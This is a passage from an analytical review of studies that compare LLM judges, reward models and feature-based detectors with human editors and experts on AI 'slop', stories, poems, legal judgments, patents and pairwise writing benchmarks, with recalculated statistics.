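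Logistic regression did best when it used only the syntactic features, with an AUROC of 0.64. PCA followed by LDA reached 0.68, also using only those features.

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces overlapping features with uncorrelated ones, called components, without using the editors' labels. The first component is the weighted sum of the features that varies most across the texts. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With standardized sentence length and tree depth, for instance, the first component is roughly their sum, which is high for long, complicated sentences. The second is roughly tree depth minus sentence length, which is high for sentences with more nesting than their length would suggest.

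Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does use them. It chooses the weights that best separate slop from other texts, relative to how much texts vary within each group:

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average component values of the slop and the other texts, and S describes the variation within the groups. If the components are uncorrelated within each group, each weight is the difference in averages divided by the component's variance. For example, if slop texts average 0.4 higher on the first component (variance 1.6) and 0.3 higher on the second (variance 0.4), the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The second component gets three times the weight despite the smaller difference in averages, because individual texts vary less on it.

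Shaib and colleagues allowed up to n − 1 components for n texts. With that many components, a linear boundary can perfectly fit any set of labels, even random ones, so only results on held-out texts are informative. Their AUROC of 0.68 suggests that they report held-out results, since a perfect fit would give an AUROC of 1.

The ranking of the feature sets differed by domain. Automatic metrics did best on news. Syntax did well on the question-answering passages, but with a wider confidence interval. The 2025 version combined all available metrics in one model and reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score the share of slop in the data, which was 0.25 for news and 0.27 for question answering. The feature model scored about twice as high, at 0.52 and 0.55.

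These models clearly detect some signal, but they are far less successful than e-rater and Page's program were on school essays. Restriction of range probably explains part of the gap, because GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro all produce fluent, grammatical articles.

### LLM judges and the slop label

Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 essentially the same guide the editors had, with definitions and examples of the faults, and asked them whether each text was slop. The table's last column is a calculation explained below.

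| Judge | Texts labelled slop | Precision | Recall | κ | Highest κ possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

A judge that labelled texts at random would have a precision of 0.34, because the editors labelled 34% of the texts as slop. GPT-5 and o3-mini had only slightly higher precision than that, and DeepSeek-V3 had lower.

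The judges used the label so rarely that none of them could have had a high κ. Take GPT-5 at its best, with every text it labelled slop among the 34% that the editors labelled slop. It would then agree with them on those 8% and on the 66% that nobody labelled slop, which makes 74%. Agreement by chance is 0.08 × 0.34 + 0.92 × 0.66, or 0.634. So

highest κ = (0.74 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634) ≈ 0.29

GPT-5's actual κ was 0.01, so the low number of texts it labeled "slop" explains only part of the failure. The editors also disagreed with most of the "slop" labels it did give. If labeling too few texts had been the only problem, a researcher could have asked GPT-5 for a score and lowered the cut-off, as with the judges that scored English learners' essays too low.

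The published figures are not fully consistent. DeepSeek-V3's recall of 0.08 means that it caught 8% of the texts the editors labelled slop, or 2.7% of all texts. At a precision of 0.25, it must have labelled about 11% of all texts slop, but the table lists 3%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 11%, while the table lists 8%. Averaging over editors or domains in different ways could produce such gaps. Either way, all three judges used the label far less often than the editors did.

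### One fault at a time

For the revised version, Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, giving it only the relevant part of the guide. GPT-5 then highlighted faults more often. The table shows how often the editors and GPT-5 highlighted at least one passage for each fault.

| Code | Editors | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 32% | 100% |
| Bias | 14% | 91% |
| Relevance | 27% | 91% |
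| Coherence | 32% | 82% |
| Tone | 56% | 77% |
| Factuality | 23% | 73% |
| Structure | 55% | 68% |

GPT-5 labeled 8% of texts as slop but highlighted at least one passage for density in every article. Naming a single fault in the prompt apparently leads GPT-5 to find an example of it. A researcher who used only one of these two prompts could conclude that GPT-5 is much too lenient or much too strict.

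The study also gives scores for GPT-5's detection of each fault, but some are inconsistent with the rates in the table. For bias, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.84. But if GPT-5 found bias in 91% of articles and the editors in 14%, its precision couldn't exceed 0.14 / 0.91, or about 0.15. Even with perfect recall, F1 would be at most 0.27.

GPT-5 may have quoted some passages to show that a fault was absent, which would inflate the rates in the table. Among the phrases it used most in its explanations were "the article stays focused" (56 times) and "no clear factual inaccuracies" (49 times). Shaib and colleagues don't establish whether this happened. About 82% of the cases in the same test were positive, so GPT-5's overall precision of 0.81 was no better than it would have been if it had answered "yes" every time.

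### Finding the passages

An editor can use a list of bad sentences even if people don't agree on what counts as slop overall. Shaib and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 to quote the offending passages and measured how many characters overlapped with the editors' highlighting. They repeated the test with one, three and five worked examples in the prompt, and also fine-tuned a much smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

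| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, one example | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, five examples | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The study's text gives different figures from its table. In the text, GPT-5 has a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.12 without examples, and a precision of 0.13 and a recall of 0.19 with five. The small fine-tuned Qwen model has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.22. The table's figures are preferable because the table reports every condition in the same way. Qwen does better than GPT-5 in both sets of figures.

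GPT-5's precision of 0.14 is not evidence of skill, since it may be no better than random highlighting. In the articles used for the test of single faults, the editors' marks total about 1,150 characters per article, counting overlapping marks more than once. An 870-word article has a little over 5,000 characters, so the editors marked up to about a fifth of it, and random highlighting would have a precision of up to about 0.2. This estimate is rough because the two tests may not have used the same articles.

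Examples hardly changed what GPT-5 highlighted. With five examples, its highlights still overlapped with its original ones at an F1 of around 0.65, several times its overlap with the editors. The explanations from o3-mini were overwhelmingly about density and seldom mentioned coherence, tone, bias, relevance or factuality, although the editors used all of those codes. Wordiness may be the easiest fault to explain from a single sentence, whereas judging irrelevance requires the rest of the article.

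Fine-tuning helped more. The training data included the editors' marks and passages from LAMP, a collection of AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. The researchers used LAMP's travel writing, food writing and creative non-fiction, but not its fiction. They converted its categories to their own codes, classing clichés as faults of tone and lack of detail as a fault of relevance. The fine-tuned model marked nothing in 44% of the held-out texts, and the editors often marked nothing either.

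On texts where the editors had marked something, about half of what the fine-tuned model highlighted matched their marks (precision 0.48), but it missed more than three-quarters of what they had marked (recall 0.22). It might save an editor some time on a first pass, but it misses too much to clear a text for publication.

### A reward model trained on other editors' work

Shaib and colleagues also tried the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), trained on professional writers' edits of AI drafts. Because the training data consisted of paragraphs, they split the news articles into paragraphs to score them.

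| Texts | Correlation with slop label | Correlation with number of marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Question answering | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The researchers report these as positive numbers, though they mean that texts with more faults got lower quality scores.

In news articles, WQRM's scores correlated about twice as strongly with the number of faults (0.48) as with the slop label (0.25). This is partly because a yes/no label doesn't record how many faults an article has. If the label split the articles by their number of faults, and those numbers were normally distributed, the correlation would fall from 0.48 to about 0.37. The remaining drop to 0.25 probably reflects differences in where each editor drew the line between minor faults and slop. A count of marked passages therefore seems to be a better target than the label for training or testing an evaluator.

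WQRM was at a disadvantage on the question-answering passages. Its scores for them fell mostly between 5.5 and 7.0, a narrower range than for the news articles, and its training data was a different kind of writing.

### Comparing the evaluators with a second editor

Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither LLM judges nor linear models can fully approximate human assessments of slop. For the label, this raises the question of whether one editor could fully approximate another's assessments.

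Converting everyone's yes/no answers to AUROC makes them comparable. For an evaluator that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of clean texts it leaves unlabelled. If two editors use the label equally often, it is also (1 + κ)/2. The pairs of editors, with κ from −0.12 to 0.11, would therefore score between 0.44 and 0.56 against each other. The models' precision and recall imply an AUROC of about 0.51 for GPT-5 and o3-mini and about 0.48 for DeepSeek-V3.

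So the LLM judges predicted an editor's label about as badly as another editor would have. The feature models did better, at 0.64 and 0.68, partly because they give graded scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, using a single cut-off would lower the figures to about 0.60 and 0.63. Unlike the LLM judges, the feature models also learned from the editors' labels, and with so few texts, their lead over editors is uncertain. But these results give no sign that they do worse than an editor would. The same seems true of WQRM, whose scores correlated at 0.25 with the label in news. If two editors correlate at 0.11, even a perfect evaluator would reach only 0.33 against one of them.

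Low agreement between editors doesn't fully explain why the LLM judges differed from them. The judges were also more lenient overall, calling 3% to 8% of texts slop, while the editors called 34% slop. That difference would matter to anyone who used the judges to filter articles.

The evidence that models fall short of editors is stronger for highlighted passages. Editors matched each other's highlighting at 0.64 to 0.80, while GPT-5 reached at most 0.16 and the fine-tuned Qwen about 0.3. The true gap is smaller, because the editors' scores include credit for texts that both left unmarked. A fair test would score people and models only on texts that an editor had marked, and would also score random highlighting. Still, GPT-5 would need to improve a great deal to reach even the modest overlap of 0.25 in the invented example above.

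### Later work on counted faults

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with other editors or with judges newer than GPT-5. The October 2026 revision still reports results for the same three LLM judges, all from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

Developers also use simpler measures of slop. *Output-Space Search* (2026) describes one of them, the EQ-Bench Slop-Score, which combines the frequency of overused words (60% of the score), contrasts of the form "not X, but Y" (25%) and overused three-word phrases (15%). It covers parts of what the editors called structure and tone, but it does not measure relevance.

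SlopBench is the closest thing to a follow-up, though it ranks language models instead of texts and uses website visitors instead of editors. Roongta and colleagues collected 19,928 outputs from 18 models on 112 everyday writing tasks. Their score is a sum, with weights they chose themselves, of four features a program can count: length beyond what the task required, repeated openings, uniform paragraph lengths and stock phrases. Visitors saw pairs of outputs for the same task and picked the sloppier one.

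If the score measured what visitors disliked, models with more counted slop should have had lower ratings. The correlation was −0.115, with a 95% interval from −0.55 to 0.37. As Roongta and colleagues acknowledge, the votes were too noisy to settle this. They simulated a contest between 18 equally sloppy models, and 15 of the 18 real ratings fell within the range that chance alone would produce 90% of the time.

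They had planned to treat low variety of vocabulary as a sign of slop, but rejected this feature because all 18 models used a more varied vocabulary than the human writing they were compared with, in all four kinds of text. They also rejected "delve" and "tapestry", which many readers associate with AI, because these words were typically no more common in the models' texts than in the human ones. A feature model fitted to the output of older language models could therefore lose accuracy as language models' writing changes.

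Counting faults has worked better for scientific papers. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured six faults in how the parts of a paper connect, such as figures that no other section mentions, citations that the writer doesn't relate to other work, and results without a concrete example. The study paired 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on similar problems. The combined measure identified the AI paper 85.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable the words are.

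The measures that picked out AI papers were also somewhat related to expert judgments of quality. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, papers that reviewers rated 2 had an average estimated 26% chance of being AI-written, compared with 12% for papers rated 9. The measures separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. Reviewers rate the research as well as the writing, so this is only indirect evidence about prose. But it suggests that a program can count some of the faults that Shaib and colleagues' features missed, if it measures how a whole document fits together.

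However, when Oh and colleagues told a language model about the faults and asked it to revise the papers, its revisions lowered the scores without repairing the reasoning. They got better results from a system that checked every proposed change against the original manuscript and the experiment records.

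## LLM scores compared with expert ratings of literary and professional writing

Copy editors checking for slop look for faults, but a story can have no faults and still be dull. Experts who rate literature therefore also consider qualities such as originality and surprise, and those who rate patents or court judgments consider whether the document serves its purpose. Several researchers have compared LLM and human scores of the same literary or professional texts. Their results range from no positive correlation to a correlation of 0.87.

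### Short stories

*Art or Artifice* adapts a psychological test of creative thinking into the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 yes/no tests grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied it to 48 stories, 12 by professional authors and 36 by language models. They completed more than 2,000 tests, or about three readings of each story. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models'.

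In *Art or Artifice*, experts agreed moderately on individual tests (Fleiss' kappa was 0.41) and more strongly on the total number of tests a story passed. The researchers then had LLMs apply the same tests, and none of the models' results correlated positively with the experts'.

Disagreement between experts can't explain that failure. If two experts say "yes" equally often, their κ of 0.41 is also their correlation, so a perfect judge would correlate with either one at about √0.41, or 0.64. The large difference in quality between the professionals' and the models' stories should also have made the task easier. But these LLMs were from 2023, and later ones such as Claude 3.5, which Li and colleagues tested on the machine-written stories, did better.

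Professional writers wrote the human stories in *Art or Artifice*. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared LLMs with ordinary people instead. The researchers asked 60 British residents and 60 LLMs for stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After removing unsuitable entries, they had 431 stories.

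The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience. They and three LLM judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, rated every story. Ninety-six members of the public rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. The table shows the average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
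| Members of the public | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts preferred the human stories, while the public and the LLM judges preferred the LLMs' stories. The experts and the LLM judges were each consistent as a group, but they applied different standards. Across the qualities they rated, the intraclass correlation was between 0.62 and 0.90 for the experts and between 0.86 and 0.94 for the LLM judges.

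Ismayilzada and colleagues don't report the correlation between the judges' and experts' scores, but their averages and standard deviations allow an estimate. The average scores of human and LLM stories differ by 1.25 for the experts and by 1.85 in the opposite direction for the judges. With equal numbers of human and LLM stories, this contributes ¼ × 1.25 × (−1.85), or −0.58, to the covariance. The standard deviations across all the stories are about 0.92 for the experts and 1.14 for the judges. If the scores were unrelated within each group of stories, the overall correlation would be −0.58 / (0.92 × 1.14), or about −0.55. If they correlated perfectly within each group, it would still be about −0.12.

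The result shows which source each group of raters preferred, but it gives very little evidence about whether an LLM judge can pick the best of ten stories by the same model. A developer who filters drafts needs to know how well LLM scores correlate with expert ratings within the LLM stories, and that correlation could be high or zero.

The experts may have disliked the LLM stories partly because they read so many of them. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the LLMs' stories, while the most repeated five-word phrases in the human stories occurred twice. The experts read all 431 stories, but the average member of the public rated about 14. A phrase that seems vivid once may become tiresome when it recurs across many stories, and a judge that sees one story per prompt doesn't encounter that repetition. Recognizing the LLM stories may also have lowered the experts' ratings,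 since they correctly guessed whether a person or an LLM wrote the story 94% of the time. But the public guessed correctly 81% of the time and still gave the LLM stories higher ratings.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also ran regressions to see which features predicted each group's ratings. The experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more in meaning from others written from the same three words (standardized weight 0.56), while the LLM judges gave these stories lower ratings (−0.58). The number of different words in a story had a weight of 0.42 for the LLM judges, 0.37 for the public and 0.03 for the experts. The researchers conclude that linguistic complexity looks like creativity to untrained readers. However, the regressions don't account for whether a person or an LLM wrote each story. LLM stories were longer and more alike, so anyone who preferred them for any reason would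 seem to reward length and similarity.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested stories by newer models. They took 100 stories that people had posted to an online writing forum and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 write 20 each. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, scored every story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, with a separate prompt for each quality so that one score couldn't influence another.

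The human raters were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people with no academic connection. Few if any were experts in fiction. They gave the LLM stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge gave all 100 LLM stories a 5 for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90.

Tutone and colleagues compared the judge with the volunteers on the human stories only, because a correlation cannot be calculated when every score is the same. Kendall's τ was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

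Noisy human ratings account for some of this weakness. Each story had only about 2.2 ratings, and the study doesn't report how well the volunteers agreed. If two volunteers' ratings correlated at 0.31, as readers' did in the 1961 study of essay grading, the average of 2.2 ratings would have a reliability of about 0.50. A perfect judge would then reach a τ of about 0.50, so the τ of 0.31 for elaboration would be a fair result.

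The result for surprise is harder to attribute to disagreement among the raters. The crowd workers who rated the HANNA stories agreed very little about surprise, but even if the volunteers agreed equally little, a perfect judge would reach a τ of about 0.3. With 100 stories, if the true τ were zero, chance would shift the measured value by only about 0.13 in either direction.

Translation may have made the comparison between human and LLM stories less reliable by hiding differences in style that an expert reading the originals would notice. Volunteers could read in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was rating an LLM's prose.

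### Ranking poems in small batches

In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025), Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues got a much better result with older models. They used 90 poems that Carolyn Lamb and colleagues had collected in 2015. They labelled 30 poems from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, as good; 30 from magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem as medium; and 30 from a beginners' web forum, where they had received no positive comments, as bad. They then tested whether an evaluator could recover that order.

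Lamb's non-expert readers tended to prefer the forum poems, the reverse of the expected ranking, and their quality ratings correlated at −0.33 with venue. Of their criteria, novelty matched venue best, with a correlation of 0.38.

When the LLMs classified one poem at a time, GPT-4o's correlation with venue was 0.62 and Claude 3 Opus's was 0.57. Both overused the middle category. Claude put 47 of the 90 poems there, and GPT-4o labelled only 11 poems bad.

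Sawicki and colleagues then borrowed forced choice, a method from psychological testing that makes raters compare items so they can't give them all similar scores. Each prompt contained 15 poems, five from each group, in random order. The model had to give the best poem a 5 and the worst a 1, and list all 15 from best to worst. The first poem earned 15 points, the second 14, and so on down to 1. The researchers repeated this with 100 different batches, so each poem appeared about 17 times, and ranked the poems by their average points.

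Claude 3 Opus's quality ranking of the poems had a correlation of 0.87 with venue, and GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.82. Ranking the poems in small batches seems to have mattered, because Claude's correlation was only 0.57 when it ranked all 90 in one prompt, even after averaging ten attempts.

The correlation of 0.87 compares the top 30 poems in the ranking with the good group, the next 30 with the medium group and the last 30 with the bad group. If no poem was off by two groups, this value means that 16 of the 90 poems were placed in the wrong third.

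Claude's success came mostly from identifying the forum poems. A perfect ranking would give the good, medium and bad poems averages of 13, 8 and 3 points. Claude's averages were 11.7, 9.1 and 3.3, so it separated the forum poems from the rest almost perfectly but was less accurate at distinguishing between the two kinds of magazine. A judge that put all the forum poems last and ordered the others at random would have a correlation of about 0.75.

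Whether this amounts to judging quality depends on how well a poem's venue reflects its quality. The editors of *Poetry* are experts who read a great many submissions, so their choices reflect expert judgment. But editors also choose poems that suit their magazine, perhaps by poets they know, and the labels don't rank the 30 poems within each group. The study shows that the LLMs beat non-experts at predicting where a poem appeared, but because no panel of experts rated the 90 poems, it doesn't show how the LLMs would compare with poets or editors.

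Claude's scores on other criteria suggest that it was applying one general impression of each poem. Sawicki and colleagues asked it to judge innovativeness, defined as being unlike other poems it had seen, and separately to judge similarity to such poems. A poem that is high on one should be low on the other. Yet Claude ranked the more professional *Poetry* poems highest on both, with averages of 10.8 and 11.2 points respectively, and the forum poems lowest on both.

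The models may also have recognized some of the poems or poets. The poems had been published at least nine years before the models came out, and the output format in the prompt included each poet's name and the poem's title. A model could therefore predict the venue from a poet's reputation without evaluating the poem. Sawicki and colleagues don't report a test for this. Repeating the experiment with anonymous, newly written poems would show whether the results depended on recognition, and having poets rate the same batches would provide a better standard for evaluating the LLM judge.

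### Legal and patent writing

Professional documents must be correct as well as readable, and an LLM judge may confuse the two. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment on an invented case. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the three drafts. GPT-4o used the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

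| Author of the draft | Substance out of 90: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language out of 10: committee | Language: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 11B | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The committee failed all three drafts, which needed 50 out of 100 to pass, while GPT-4o gave them totals of 85 to 90. They disagreed most about the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every draft 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every draft 28. The drafts misapplied real provisions, and some cited provisions that don't exist.

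GPT-4o gave all three drafts the same mark for language, so coming within a point of the committee's mark on two of them is weak evidence that it judged them accurately. The committee gave Bielik's draft zero for legal terminology and found its text too terse to follow, while GPT-4o gave it 4 out of 5 for terminology.

Karp and colleagues report that the drafts initially seemed legally valid even to the committee, which found the errors on closer reading. GPT-4o seems to have graded them on that first impression, although it had the correct analysis to compare against. A detailed rubric and a model answer therefore don't guarantee a sound mark. The study used only three drafts and a judge from 2024, so it can't show how often LLM judges make this mistake or whether newer ones still do.

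*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) used more texts but only one expert. The researchers used LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to draft patent applications from scientific reports. A separate LLM judge scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five criteria. It did this five times, and the researchers averaged the scores. A patent attorney scored 22 of the drafts on the same criteria.

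| Criterion | Correlation with attorney | Mean absolute error | Average of judge minus attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure quality | 0.825 | 2.61 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure strength | 0.624 | 3.41 | +3.41 |
| Filing readiness | 0.207 | 1.57 | +1.57 |
| Claim strength | 0.103 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Prosecution resilience | 0.042 | 1.58 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.717 | 1.85 | +1.85 |

Claims define what the patent protects, disclosure is the description of the invention, and prosecution resilience is how well the application would survive a patent examiner's objections. On every criterion except claim strength, the mean absolute error equals the average difference, so the judge almost never scored a draft lower than the attorney did.

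The overall correlation of 0.717 comes mostly from the figures and the disclosure. With 22 drafts, its 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.87. Because only one attorney rated the drafts, it is unknown how closely attorneys would agree with each other, and the judge could be close to that limit or well below it.

The correlation of 0.103 for claim strength is also weaker evidence against the judge than it appears. The judge's scores differed from the attorney's by only a third of a point on average. Errors that small can occur with such a low correlation only if the attorney gave nearly all the drafts about the same score, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 points, which left almost no differences to rank. Testing whether the judge can recognize weak claims would require drafts whose claims differ more in strength. The low correlation for prosecution resilience may have the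 same cause.

Koike-Akino and colleagues also let a model revise its drafts over four rounds using the judge's reports. For drafts that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its fastest mode, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71, compared with 6.33 when the model revised without the reports. The researchers caution that a professional might not see the same improvement. The judge already overrated the disclosure by more than three points, and a model could raise its score by adding to the disclosure without strengthening the claims.

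### Criteria that judges match better and worse

A single correlation for creativity or quality can hide large differences between criteria. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, measured these differences on 200 short literary texts in Persian, many only a sentence long. People wrote half the texts and GPT-3.5 the other half. Five annotators, whom the researchers don't present as experts, rated six qualities from 1 to 3. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the annotators' mean ratings and the scores of seven LLM judges, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

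| Quality | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges did best on qualities that a reader can point to in the text, such as detail or an unusual image, and worst on the text's effect on the reader. Tutone and colleagues found something similar in stories, where their judge came closest to readers on elaboration and had no measurable agreement with them on surprise. In the patent study, the judge did well at ranking drafts on figures and disclosure, which an evaluator can inspect directly. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o missed legal errors that the committee found by checking the law against the facts.

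Originality fits this pattern less well. The judges of Persian texts did better on it than on anything else, but Tutone and colleagues' judge correlated only weakly with readers on originality and had no statistically significant correlation with them on novelty. Text length might explain the difference, since a judge can spot a stale metaphor in one sentence but needs the whole story to recognize a stale plot. This is a guess, because the judges and raters also differed.

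The human ratings may explain some of the difference between criteria. People probably agree less about whether a line is moving than about whether it is detailed, which would limit how closely LLM scores could match human ratings of emotion.

An LLM judge asked for a single creativity score may still base it on whichever criterion is easiest to score. Tutone and colleagues found that their judge's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores. The volunteers' creativity ratings were related to their ratings of all the other qualities, most strongly those such as novelty, originality and surprise.

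Modarres and colleagues tried three common ways of improving the LLM judges: adding rated examples to the prompt, taking a majority vote among models, and having models debate. None helped consistently. They then replaced the judges with word statistics, one for each of the three qualities that LLMs handled best. They measured originality by how unusual the text was, both overall and for its topic, variety of ideas by how the words clustered by meaning, and elaboration by how varied the vocabulary was. These measures matched or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall on those qualities, at a much lower cost. The researchers didn't propose a word statistic for emotion or attractiveness, where the LLM judges were weakest.

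## LLM judges and reward models on pairs of texts

Researchers usually test reward models by giving them two texts written for the same prompt and checking whether they pick the one that people preferred. The same test works for LLM judges. Because it compares choices instead of scores, it doesn't matter if an evaluator marks too high or too low.

The drawback is that pairwise accuracy depends heavily on where the pairs come from. Suppose that in a share h of the pairs, a person wrote one text and an AI wrote the other, and the benchmark always counts the human text as better. A program that detects AI text perfectly and guesses on all other pairs will have an accuracy of

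h + (1 − h)/2 = 0.5 + h/2

If h is 40%, the detector scores 70%, while an evaluator that always prefers the AI text and guesses on the remaining pairs scores 30%. Neither can tell good writing from bad, even though their scores differ by 40 points.

### The Writing Quality Benchmark

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs.

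| Dataset | Texts in each pair | Source of the label | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Three experts ranked the stories | 144 |
| LAMP test set | AI paragraphs with and without edits | Three professional writers ranked the versions | 1,206 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and MFA students imitating them | Assumption that the author wrote better | 300 |
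| Synthetic Mirror | Award-winning authors and AI imitations | Assumption that the author wrote better | 1,120 |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts | Votes by the public | 1,959 |

Every dataset except LM Arena includes each pair twice, once in each order, so an evaluator that always picks the first text scores 50%. Without the repeats there are 3,344 pairs.

Chakrabarty and colleagues list four of the datasets as expert-judged and LM Arena as crowd-judged. Experts ranked texts side by side for only two of the four, Art or Artifice and LAMP, which have 675 different pairs between them. For the other two, Style Mimic and Synthetic Mirror, the researchers assumed that a published passage by someone like Alice Munro or Haruki Murakami is better than an imitation. That is probably right most of the time, but it means the labels are based on who wrote the text.

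The table shows pairwise accuracy for six evaluators. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, used as LLM judges without examples. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, and Pangram is a commercial AI detector. WQRM is the best version of the model that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on LAMP's edited paragraphs. The last column is recalculated without Synthetic Mirror and LAMP.

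| Evaluator | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Average of five | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% | 64.3% |
| Skywork | 90.3% | 68.1% | 54.2% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 60.5% | 52.6% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% | 70.8% |
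| Pangram | 100.0% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% | 56.1% |
| WQRM | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% | 66.3% |

The averages give each dataset equal weight, so 144 story comparisons count as much as 1,959 public votes. Skywork's 60.5% is far below its 93% on RewardBench, a test of general chatbot answers.

### Quality or AI detection

GPT-4o's 7.5% accuracy on Synthetic Mirror is much worse than guessing. To make these pairs, Chakrabarty and colleagues had an LLM summarize the content and style of a paragraph from a *New Yorker* story, then had GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a paragraph of the same length from the summary, in the author's style. The benchmark counts the AI paragraph as worse, but GPT-4o preferred it 92.5% of the time. Reversing all its answers would make it more accurate than Skywork, so it was responding to a real difference between the texts.

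One pair includes a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux about a dinner at a restaurant that treated her and her father with contempt. The AI version states its theme directly, calling the dinner "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". An LLM judge preferred the AI version and praised its emotional depth.

Giving GPT-4o five worked examples raised its accuracy on Synthetic Mirror to 39.5% and its overall average to 54.3%. Nearly half of the overall gain came from that dataset. On LAMP, where professional writers had ranked the paragraphs, the examples raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

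Pangram has the opposite preference. It estimates whether an AI wrote a text, not how good the text is, but its average of 65.0% is slightly higher than o3's and almost exactly what the formula above predicts. A perfect detector would get 100% on Synthetic Mirror. Art or Artifice has one human story and three AI stories for each prompt, so half of the six possible pairs include the human story (Chakrabarty and colleagues say a quarter). If the human story always ranked first, a perfect detector would get 75% there. With 50% on the other three datasets, its average would be 65%.

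WQRM's 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror therefore doesn't show that it recognizes good prose, because it would get about the same result by detecting AI text. It may do both, but award-winning authors usually write better than GPT-4o, so these pairs can't separate the two abilities. This matters to a developer who wants to pick the best of ten drafts by one model, because all ten are AI text.

Newer LLMs may make this dataset even less informative. Accuracy on it rose from 7.5% with GPT-4o to 25.8% with o1 and 67.7% with o3. A model that recognizes AI text and has learned that critics dislike it could get a near-perfect score without evaluating the prose.

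### How much of WQRM's lead remains

WQRM's average is 9.9 points higher than o3's. Synthetic Mirror contributes 6.4 points of that lead and LAMP contributes 6.2. On the other three datasets, o3 averages 70.8% and WQRM 66.3%, which reduces the overall lead by 2.7 points. The LAMP test paragraphs were new to WQRM, but it was trained on a thousand others from the same collection, with the same kinds of AI faults and edits.

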